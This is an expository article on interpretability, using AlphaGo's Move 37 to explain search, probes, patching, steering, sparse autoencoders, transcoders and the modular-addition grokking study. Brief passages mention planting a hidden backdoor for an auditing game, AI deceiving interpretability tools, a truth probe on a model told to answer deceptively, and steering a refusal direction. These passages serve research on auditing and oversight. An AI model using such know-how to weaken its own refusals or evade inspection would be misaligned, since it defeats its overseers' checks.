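# Recovering the knowledge behind surprising AI outputs from a model's internal representations

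## What counts as recovering the knowledge behind a surprising output?

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles, four games to one at the board game Go. AlphaGo had learned most of its skill from millions of example positions. Its 37th move in the second game, now known as "Move 37", has become the standard example of an output from a learned system that experts did not expect and could not readily explain. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such systems, want to know whether anyone can recover the knowledge behind an output like that, explain it in terms people understand, and check that the explanation is correct.

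AlphaGo was playing Black on 10 March. It placed a stone diagonally next to a white one on the right side of the board, a pressing move that Go players call a shoulder hit. Shoulder hits are ordinary, but this one was on the fifth line, further from the edge than was customary. An English-language commentator said he had thought it was a mistake. Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost to AlphaGo the previous October and then advised its builders. He also found the move odd, but after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the black stones already on the board. Lee resigned. "At no time did I feel that I was leading," he said at the press conference, according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016).

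After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. It gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game he won.

Later, stronger programs rate Move 37 as good, but less exceptional than its reputation suggests. They find several other moves about equally good, and their estimate of who is winning hardly changes after it is played. In AI Sensei's analysis, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the open-source program KataGo would have made one exchange of stones first and then played the same move.

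### How AlphaGo chose a move

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a new list to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, over millions of examples, until the final output comes close to what the trainers want.

Activations are the numbers that each layer of a network computes while processing an input. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a version of AlphaGo in which one of the networks produced 192 numbers per layer for every point on the board, or almost 70,000 activations per layer for a single position. A representation is the way information is laid out in those activations, such as which patterns of numbers correspond to a threatened group of stones or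 a secure corner. It forms during training and nobody writes it down, so people have to examine the network to find out what it contains. They also have to account for what the programmers put in. AlphaGo's input already included, for each point, features such as the number of empty points adjoining a chain of stones, so finding that quantity inside the network would not be a discovery.

AlphaGo combined two kinds of network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores possible continuations. The policy network gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players to predict the human's move, which it did correctly in 57% of positions held back from training. The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a separate game that AlphaGo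 had played against itself. During the search, the policy network narrows the options to promising moves, and the value network makes it unnecessary to follow every line to the end of the game.

Which of these produced the figure of 1 in 10,000? The public statements are vague. Google Arts & Culture carries a professional player's remark that it came "from AlphaGo's calculations", and Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, credit it to AlphaGo's team. The human-trained policy network is by far the likeliest source, since an estimate of what a strong human would play is exactly what it outputs. DeepMind had a second policy network, which it had improved through self-play and which beat the human-trained one in more than 80% of games, but its probabilities are not estimates of human behaviour. Silver and colleagues also found that the weaker, human-trained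 network worked better inside the search, presumably because humans choose a more varied set of promising moves. So the network that measured how unlikely Move 37 was for a human probably also told the search where to look. (Their paper covers the version of October 2015. DeepMind had upgraded every part by the time of the match in Seoul.)

The search runs as a long series of simulations. Each one starts from the current position and moves down the tree of continuations, and at every position s it picks the move a with the highest value of

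Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and the sum under the root counts the tries of all moves b from that position. The constant c, which DeepMind set to 5, controls how much the search explores. Q is the average of the evaluations from earlier simulations through the move. Each evaluation is the average of the value network's estimate and the result of a very fast playout to the end of the game, scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After the search, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

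A move with a tiny probability can rank first, as in the following example. All the numbers are invented except the constant 5 and the probability of 0.0001. Move A is the natural move, with a probability of 0.40 and an average evaluation (Q) of 0.10. Move B has a probability of 0.0001, and its Q starts at 0 because the search has never tried it.

| Tries so far | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
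| 10,000 (A 8,000, B none) | 0.10 + 5 × 0.40 × 100 / 8,001 = 0.125 | 0 + 5 × 0.0001 × 100 / 1 = 0.050 |
| 50,000 (A 40,000, B none) | 0.10 + 5 × 0.40 × 223.6 / 40,001 = 0.1112 | 0 + 5 × 0.0001 × 223.6 / 1 = 0.1118 |
| 50,100 (A 40,000, B 100) | 0.10 + 5 × 0.40 × 223.8 / 40,001 = 0.1112 | 0.30 + 5 × 0.0001 × 223.8 / 101 = 0.3011 |

B trails A for a long time, but its bonus grows with the square root of the total number of tries, and at around 50,000 B narrowly passes A. Suppose the positions after B then turn out well and its first hundred evaluations average 0.30. B's bonus has nearly vanished by this point, but B leads on its evaluations alone, and the search will keep returning to it as long as they stay high. AlphaGo still won't play B until it has more tries than A's 40,000. To handle such cases, the match version searched longer whenever the most-tried move and the best-evaluated move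 differed.

Whether the search returns to B also depends partly on luck. If the value network had rated the position after B at 0.30 but the first fast playout had ended in a loss, B's average would have been −0.35, and on these numbers the search would not have returned to B until the total had passed three million.

So the reason for a move may lie partly in the search and not in the weights. Someone who studied only the policy network in this example would see that it gave B a probability of 1 in 10,000, but would find nothing to explain why AlphaGo played it. A proper explanation would have to include the positions that the search reached after B and whatever in the value network makes them score well. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of DeepMind's later program AlphaZero, treats both the network and the search as essential for this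 reason. But a later network can have in its weights what AlphaGo may have needed a long search to find. A recent KataGo network, without any search, gives Move 37 a probability of about a quarter.

### Superhuman in what way, and surprising to whom?

Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of superhuman ability. The first is computing power. Early chess engines took their ideas from people and won by examining far more variations. The second is new reasoning over ideas people already have, such as combining familiar chess principles in a way no human teacher would recommend. The third is knowledge that people lack altogether. Predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence may be an example, since AI systems can do it and unaided humans cannot.

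The distinction matters because each of the three leaves something different to recover. If a move came from raw computing power, there may be no compact idea behind it, only a very large number of variations that happened to favour it. Schut and colleagues cite Move 37 as an example of "machine-unique knowledge". They may be right, and the KataGo result makes it more plausible that the move reflects a judgement a network can hold without searching, but KataGo is a different network. Nobody has shown how much AlphaGo's choice of the move depended on search.

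Whether an output is surprising also depends on the observer. Move 37 surprised professionals whose sense of the game came from human play, but it might not surprise a professional who has since trained with Go programs. A human move can also be unexpected for a program, as when Lee's move 78 threw AlphaGo off in the fourth game. One of AlphaGo's developers told IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) that they looked for a bug and found none; Lee had simply played an ingenious move. A move's low probability under a model of human play is a reason to look inside the system that played it, but it doesn't establish that the move is good or that there is anything new to find.

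### Four tests of recovery

People mean quite different things when they claim to have recovered what a model knows. Four tests help to keep the claims apart.

1. *The information is present in the model.* Someone can read it from the activations, as earlier researchers did when they found human-like chess concepts in AlphaZero's network.
2. *The model uses it.* Removing or changing it alters what the model does. Silver and colleagues ran a coarse version of this test on whole components: AlphaGo with both the value network and the fast playouts won at least 95% of its games against variants with a component missing.
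3. *A stated account of it predicts new cases.* Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, build this into their definition of understanding, which is the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal. They cite a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 makes 2) by a method based on waves that researchers worked out only afterwards. Anyone who has the method can calculate what the network should do with a pair of numbers it has never met.
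4. *Someone else can learn from it.* Four chess grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying positions that illustrated concepts from its network, as Schut and colleagues report.

A claim can pass some of these tests and fail others. Information may be present in the activations but not affect the output. An account can pass the tests of prediction and teaching even if it has no connection to how the model works. Press and Golubev test prediction by applying explanations of engine moves to positions that the explainer has not seen. They state that this does not measure whether the explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. Human Go players have learned a good deal from AlphaGo's games without anyone examining the network's internals. The strongest claim would pass all four tests, and a claim about what the model itself knows needs to pass at least the tests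 of presence and use.

### Why people want it

One motive is to check an output, or a whole system, before relying on it. Evan Hubinger sets out the case in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, saw inspection as a second chance, because researchers could look at what a model had learned and, if it had learned the wrong thing, discard it and train another. His team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network so that, for example, it classifies pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A colleague then has to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the errors. Hubinger adds the important condition that the AI must not be actively trying to deceive the tools.

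People also want to learn from the systems. Schut and colleagues argue that if a program diagnoses cancer better than doctors do, passing its reasons on to doctors could advance medicine in ways that the diagnoses alone would not. Sharkey and colleagues argue more generally that when an AI outperforms the tools people have designed in a scientific field, this suggests that it represents something about the world that people don't yet know.

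Olah's proposal of "microscope AI", a name he credits to his colleague Nick Cammarata, takes this motive furthest. People would train a model to predict some body of data, study its insides to find out what it had learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves. Most plans for advanced AI instead involve deploying a system that acts, or at least one that answers questions. Hubinger explains the difference with Google Translate, which ordinarily gives users translations but as a microscope would give them access to all the knowledge of language implicit in it. The proposal is attractive for safety because the model never acts in the world.

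The microscope idea has at least two difficulties. Olah himself thought that microscopes would probably not be competitive with AI agents, and he put more hope in auditing. Ofer, a commenter on the post, pointed out that somebody still has to train the model, so a microscope is only as safe as the training that produces it. Sharkey and colleagues still list the idea among the goals of their field.

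### Has anyone traced Move 37 inside AlphaGo?

DeepMind could record a good deal about AlphaGo's individual moves. For one move in an informal game against Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues published the policy network's probabilities, the evaluations from the value network and from the playouts, the share of simulations that went to each move, and the line of play the search expected. This record is useful for seeing how the parts combined, but it covers only their outputs, so it doesn't show which features of the position made the value network's evaluation high or low.

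The same limit seems to apply to the analysis published after the Seoul match. In September 2016 DeepMind released long commentaries by Fan Hui and two other professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, on all five games, drawing on AlphaGo's assessments during play, according to the American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016). *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes AI's promise to "unearth new knowledge" and explains the program's style in Go terms, such as its use of influence and its willingness to leave a corner unsettled. These expert readings of the moves and win estimates may well be good, but nobody tested them against AlphaGo's activations.

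Outsiders could not have examined AlphaGo's internals. In the comments on evhub's post, someone asked Olah how alien the ideas inside AlphaGo Zero, a later version, might be. He replied that he could only speculate without being able to "poke around", though he thought it must have abstractions that human players lack. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post a year or so later, noted that anyone could by then inspect Go programs stronger than AlphaGo, and that some researchers had tried to visualise what such networks compute. He knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from this work, and was unsure whether that was for lack of trying. An open program like KataGo is probably the best place to try now, although an explanation found there would show only why KataGo rates the move highly.

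## How do researchers read a network's internal representations and test what it uses?

Anyone who downloads an open network such as KataGo can record every activation it computes, but the activations are unlabeled numbers. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways of interpreting them. Researchers can start from a concept they already have and look for it in the network, or they can split the network into parts and then work out what each part does. Either way, they have to check whether the network's output depends on what they found.

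### Linear probes

The usual tool for finding a known concept is the linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether someone can read a piece of information from a layer's activations. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken probes to thermometers placed inside a network. To build one, a researcher collects inputs, labels each by whether it shows the concept, runs them through the network and saves the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains the classifier on those activations and leaves the network itself unchanged. For a yes-or-no concept the probe computes

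score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive score counts as "yes". If the probe is right much more often than chance on inputs it has not met, the information is present in that layer. Training one probe per layer also shows where a concept becomes easy to read. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced the method, found that the classes a network had to tell apart became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers.

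The classifier is kept this simple because a more flexible one might learn the task by itself, with little help from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech. They also created a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of 45 tags and kept it in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well on the control task only by memorising which word has which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

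The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe could have memorised most of what it got right, even though the two were almost equally accurate on the real task. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but those on the second were more selective, at 31.4 points.

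*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to the control task, in which a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb. The best possible solver is therefore a lookup table, and the task hardly resembles language. Researchers have since designed controls for the particular shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying one of a language model's intermediate states into another run will succeed. States from early in the model's written reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperform this control.

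A low score proves little. The concept may be in the layer in a form that a linear probe can't pick up.

### A concept that is present but not used

Even a perfect probe says nothing about what the network does with the information. Imagine a tiny chess network with a layer of only two activations, h = (h₁, h₂). The first is +1 if the queens are still on the board and −1 if they are off. The second is White's lead in pawns. The output layer turns them into an evaluation:

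evaluation = 0 × h₁ + 0.5 × h₂

A probe for "queens on the board" with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 gives these results on four positions:

| Position | Queens | Activations | Probe score | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | on | (1, 2) | 1 | 1.0 |
| Q | on | (1, −1) | 1 | −0.5 |
| R | off | (−1, 2) | −1 | 1.0 |
| S | off | (−1, −1) | −1 | −0.5 |

The probe is right every time, so the concept passes the first test of recovery. The second test replaces the first activation in position P with the one from S. The activations become (−1, 2) and the probe's score flips from 1 to −1, but the evaluation stays at 0 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 because the output layer gives the first activation a weight of zero. Replacing the second activation instead gives (1, −1), and the evaluation drops to −0.5. The network therefore holds information about both the queens and the pawns but uses only the information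 about the pawns.

Real networks can also contain such unused information. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), mentions information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

### Patching and ablation

The swap in the example is activation patching. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in the respect they care about, copy part of the activations from one run into the other, and let the rest of the calculation continue. The effect is

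effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the part replaced)

where M is a number that summarises the output, such as the gap between the scores of two answers. Ablation replaces the part with zeros or with its average value. Researchers can also remove a single direction and leave everything else alone:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

With the probe's w = (1, 0), position P becomes (0, 2). The probe now scores zero and the evaluation is still 1.0. Barez and colleagues call this combination of a probe and a removal "amnesic probing".

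Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same mismatch in a trained network, and its reverse. Their network divides an image into tiles and counts the black shapes in it. In the final layers, a probe on the tiles containing shapes could read the total count with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tiles did not change the answer. The probe did much worse in the middle layers, where patching was effective. Huang and Chang took a shape that appeared in both a two-shape and a one-shape image and copied its activations from the two-shape run into the one-shape run, which changed the network's answer from 1 to 2. They tentatively suggest that the network is still collecting information from the tiles in the middle layers and has stopped by the final layers.

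*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in a network that solves Sudoku, mazes and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Linear probes recovered many facts about each puzzle. Removing the probes' directions from the network's internal state had about as much effect as removing random directions, and far less effect than intervening on the whole state.

An unchanged output doesn't prove that the network ignores the information, because a second copy elsewhere may have the same effect. When the output changes, researchers learn that the part matters but not necessarily what information it holds. In Huang and Chang's larger images, patching often moved the count towards the other image's count without reaching it.

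### Concept vectors and steering

The weights of a linear probe also define a direction in activation space. Inputs that show the concept score higher along it than inputs that don't, which makes it a concept vector. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the method for image classifiers. To get a vector for "striped", they collect pictures of striped things (30 can be enough) and a set of random pictures, train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and take the direction at right angles to the boundary. They then calculate how the network's score for an answer such as "zebra" would respond to a tiny step in that direction:

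sensitivity = ∇g(h) · v

Here g(h) is the score for "zebra" as a function of the activations, ∇g is its gradient (its rate of change with respect to each activation), and v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The final result is the share of zebra pictures with positive sensitivity. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discard the concept if the results don't differ reliably from one half.

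In the chess example the gradient is (0, 0.5) everywhere, so the sensitivity to v = (1, 0) is correctly zero. Badly chosen examples would change this result. Suppose the researcher has only P for "queens on" and S for "queens off". The difference between them is (2, 3), or about (0.55, 0.83) after scaling, and the sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.83 ≈ 0.42 in every position. The queens now seem to matter everywhere, but the whole effect comes from the pawns, because White is also ahead in the position with queens. Repeating the training against new random examples would not reveal the error if all the examples of the concept shared the flaw. Testing the vector on Q and R would reveal it, since the vector scores them −1 and 4, which is the wrong order. Kim and colleagues saw a similar problem with a vector for "CEO", which ranked pinstripes first among pictures of stripes, presumably because of the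 suits CEOs wear.

Steering goes beyond tiny steps. Researchers add a multiple of a vector to the activations during a run:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative value pushes away from the concept. Researchers often get the vector by subtracting the average activations on one set of inputs from the average on another. In language models, the difference in average activations between requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers gives a direction that can make refusals more or less likely. Steering is good evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but the same confound applies. Adding (2, 3) to position S turns it into (1, 2) and raises the evaluation from −0.5 to 1.0, and a careless researcher would attribute the increase to the queens. Barez and colleagues also warn that a vector found on one kind of input may fail on another, and that it may work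 by affecting several features at once.

### The logit lens

Language models offer a shortcut that needs no labelled examples. Their last step multiplies the final activations by a matrix, W, to produce a score (a "logit") for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word. In a transformer, the design behind most of these models, each layer adds its result to a running total, so the activations halfway through have the same length as those at the end. The logit lens applies the last step early:

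scores at layer ℓ = W h_ℓ

For example, given the sequence A B C A B, researchers might see C enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 of 12 and rank first at the last layer.

The method assumes that middle layers arrange information the same way as the last one, but they often don't. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a translation for each layer, but it learns by matching the model's final prediction, so it tends to miss the steps in between. The Jacobian lens, a version from 2026, instead calculates how a small change at one layer would, on average, affect the final activations at that point in the text and at later points. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network, according to Barez and colleagues. All three lenses can show an idea only as a token, so they would be of little help with an idea that has no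 word.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A single neuron, the unit in a network that supplies one activation, often responds to several unrelated things. This means that checking what makes each neuron respond often fails as a way to find something without knowing what to look for. The usual explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting unrelated features overlap.

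A network could represent three features with two activations by giving them the directions a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced around a circle. If only a is active, reading the activations along the three directions gives 1 for a and −0.5 for each of the others. Setting negative values to zero leaves the correct answer. If a and b are both active, the reading for each is 0.5, so the right features still appear, but at half strength. If all three are active, they add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works as long as few features are active at once. It also explains why single neurons are hard to interpret, since the first activation changes with all three features.

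Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and researchers dispute its extent. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several things even when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, often four to eight times as many features as there are activations. It works in two steps:

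z = ReLU(W_in h + b)  
ĥ = W_out z

The list z says how strongly each feature is active, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_out is one feature's direction, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises feature activity, with λ setting the balance. Suppose the activations are (−0.5, 0.87), which is feature b alone. The dictionary can reproduce them exactly with z = (0, 1, 0), but also with z = (1, 2, 1), because a, b and c sum to zero. The penalty is λ for the first z and 4λ for the second, so training favours the simpler description. Another common design drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values in z, with k typically between 32 and 150.

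The features come without names, so researchers, or language models they use, look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and guess what those inputs have in common. They then have to test the guess. Sparse autoencoders also have known faults. For example, two trained on the same activations can find quite different features, so each feature is best treated as tentative.

These features can also help explain why what a probe detects differs from what the network uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used them to study a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, which they had told to answer deceptively. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists. Removing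 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. So the probe had picked up some of what the model uses, along with much that it doesn't. Almost all the flips were from "True" to "False", whichever was correct, which suggests that these features push the model towards one answer rather than control whether it answers honestly.

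### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer holds at one moment. A transcoder imitates what a layer computes. In a transformer, attention layers move information between words, or between squares on a chessboard, and MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) transform it at each place separately. A transcoder takes the input x of an MLP layer and predicts its output y by way of sparse features:

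z = Top-K(W_E x + b_E)  
ŷ = W_D z + b_D

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program. Three players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistent the squares that activated each feature were. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, compared with 2.05 for the network's own neurons. Three raters is a small number, but the team also wrote rules for some features and checked them on a large set of positions. The rule "active on an enemy knight" matched one feature perfectly. For a feature about queen exchanges, 74.6% of activations fitted its rule, and the feature was active in 49.5% of the cases that fitted the rule.

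Researchers can then study how features combine into a circuit, a connected set that carries out an identifiable computation. With older methods, researchers look for circuits among the network's own components. They patch one connection at a time, using a separate run for each, and delete those that barely affect the output. A faster variant uses gradients to estimate every connection's effect with two forward passes and one backward pass, but it can miss interactions.

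Attribution graphs use transcoder features instead. The best-known version replaces all of a language model's MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to every later layer as well as their own. For one particular prompt, researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values and add corrections for whatever the transcoders get wrong, so that the replacement matches the model exactly. What remains is close to linear, and the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

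influence = z × (v_in · J v_out)

The source feature is active with strength z and writes the vector v_out. The matrix J describes how the fixed parts of the network carry that vector forward, and v_in is the direction the target feature reads. If z is 2 and the term in brackets is 0.3, the source contributes 0.6 to the target's input. A full calculation adds up such terms for every layer the source writes to. The graph shows the strongest links from the prompt to the answer.

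The graph describes the replacement, which may differ from the original model. In one test on an 18-layer network, the uncorrected replacement gave the same top prediction as the original on only about half of the prompts. Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph also can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. The computing required is another obstacle, since building a set of cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-9B took about 3,844 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Lin and colleagues address the attention problem by replacing the attention layers with sparse features too. They draw each link by switching off one feature and measuring the change in a later one, so their graph is already based on interventions.

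### Searching with and without labels

Barez and colleagues report that probes and other supervised methods, which are trained on labelled examples, often beat sparse autoencoders at detecting a concept or using it to steer the model. But someone has to provide the labels, so supervised methods can't find a concept that nobody has thought of.

If a program plays a surprising move by combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, which is a lesser kind of novelty, probes for those ideas and patches to test whether the program uses them might be enough to reveal the combination. If the move rests on an idea people lack, only a search without labels could find it. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders search in this way, and so does the convex optimisation that Schut and colleagues applied to AlphaZero. The difficulty is then in naming what the search finds. People describe a feature by what they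 recognise in its examples, so they may give an unfamiliar idea the nearest familiar name or dismiss it as noise. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description, but they note that most research concentrates on concepts that do have one.

### Which tests each method can meet

All of these methods address the first two tests of recovery, presence and use. The third test requires a stated explanation and new cases to check it against. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much more accurately people predict a model's behaviour with an explanation than without one. If players predict 60% of a program's moves unaided and 75% after reading an explanation of its features, the explanation has raised their accuracy by 15 percentage points. Lin and colleagues' written rules meet a narrower version of this test, since they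 predict when a feature will be active but not which move the program will choose. The fourth test is whether learners improve on new problems, and none of these methods measures that.

| Method | Is the information present? | Does the model use it? | What it adds to a predictive account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes, if it beats a suitable control | No | Which known concepts to consider |
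| Concept vector | Yes, if the examples are well chosen | In part, through sensitivity to small changes | Which way the output should move |
| Patching and ablation | Only when combined with a probe or a named feature | Yes, though backup copies can hide it | Where the relevant computation happens |
| Steering | Only when combined with a probe or a named feature | Yes, if the vector is not confounded | How the output changes with strength |
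| Logit lens | Yes, for anything that has a token | No | When an answer begins to emerge |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes, after someone has named and checked the feature | Only after ablation or steering | Candidate concepts, including unfamiliar ones |
| Transcoder and attribution graph | Yes, after someone has named and checked the features | Only after interventions on the original model | A proposed chain of steps for one input |

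## How well do these methods work where the right answer can be checked?

Nobody knows the true explanation of Move 37, so researchers can't check a proposed explanation against it. Explanations are easier to check in small networks trained on tasks that people fully understand, such as arithmetic or the rules of a board game. Researchers still don't know in advance how such a network does the task, but they know what a correct method has to achieve, they can label any input, and in the smallest cases they can run the network on every possible input.

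### Addition on a circle

The best-known success involves a small network that learned clock arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing their sum by 113). The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these within about 1,400 passes through the data, but got most of the others wrong until around 10,000 passes, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

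The finished network places each number on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention and MLP layers combine the coordinates of a and b into those of their sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)  
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output layer then gives every candidate answer c a score, and adds up the scores from all the circles:

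cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

These are textbook identities, but nobody had built them into the network.

The total peaks at the right answer because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Here the angle is k(a+b−c)/113 turns. Since 113 is prime and doesn't divide k, this is a whole number only if 113 divides a+b−c, which makes c the right answer. So with n frequencies, the right answer scores n and every other answer scores less.

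A single frequency could in principle identify the right answer, but only by a tiny margin. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is just short of 113. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score only about 1.4.

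The sum 5 + 4 modulo 7 is small enough to work by hand. For k = 1, the number 5 has coordinates (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 has (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the coordinates of 2, so going round the circle has already taken care of the remainder. The candidates score as follows:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
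|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| k = 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| All three | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The right answer wins by 0.38 with one frequency, by 1.60 with two and by 3.5 with all three.

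### How the ablations confirmed it

Nanda and colleagues noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the inputs changed. They then used ablation to test whether the network depended on these patterns. They measured the loss, a penalty that is close to zero when the network gives the right answer nearly all the probability. The intact network had a loss of 0.00000024, while guessing at random among 113 answers would give about 4.73.

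Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise. The team also ran similar tests inside the network, on ten directions in the MLP activations (a cosine and a sine for each frequency). Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones.

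This is strong evidence for presence and use. Prediction is harder to test. The network is almost always right, so anyone can predict its answers by doing the addition, and the wave account has to predict more than that. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores for all 113 candidates across all pairs. By tracking the five frequencies, the team also saw the network build its method between about 1,400 and 9,400 training passes, which its answers did not reveal because its performance on unseen pairs stayed poor.

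Theorists have since asked why training produces waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) expresses a small network's training updates in terms of its frequencies, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the question to a much wider family of tasks.

### Clock or pizza?

Within months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that the method above, which they call the "clock", is only one of several that networks learn. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed at a constant, which leaves the network without an easy way to multiply two inputs. Both kinds put the numbers on circles, but the ones with constant attention seemed to use a different method, the "pizza".

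A pizza network averages the positions of a and b. The midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

so all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle, and the network only has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite slices, the midpoint is in. It can do that with absolute values, which ReLU layers compute easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The resulting score is

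|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are, and because of it the pizza can't determine their sum from one circle when they are opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. A network needs more circles to tell such pairs apart.

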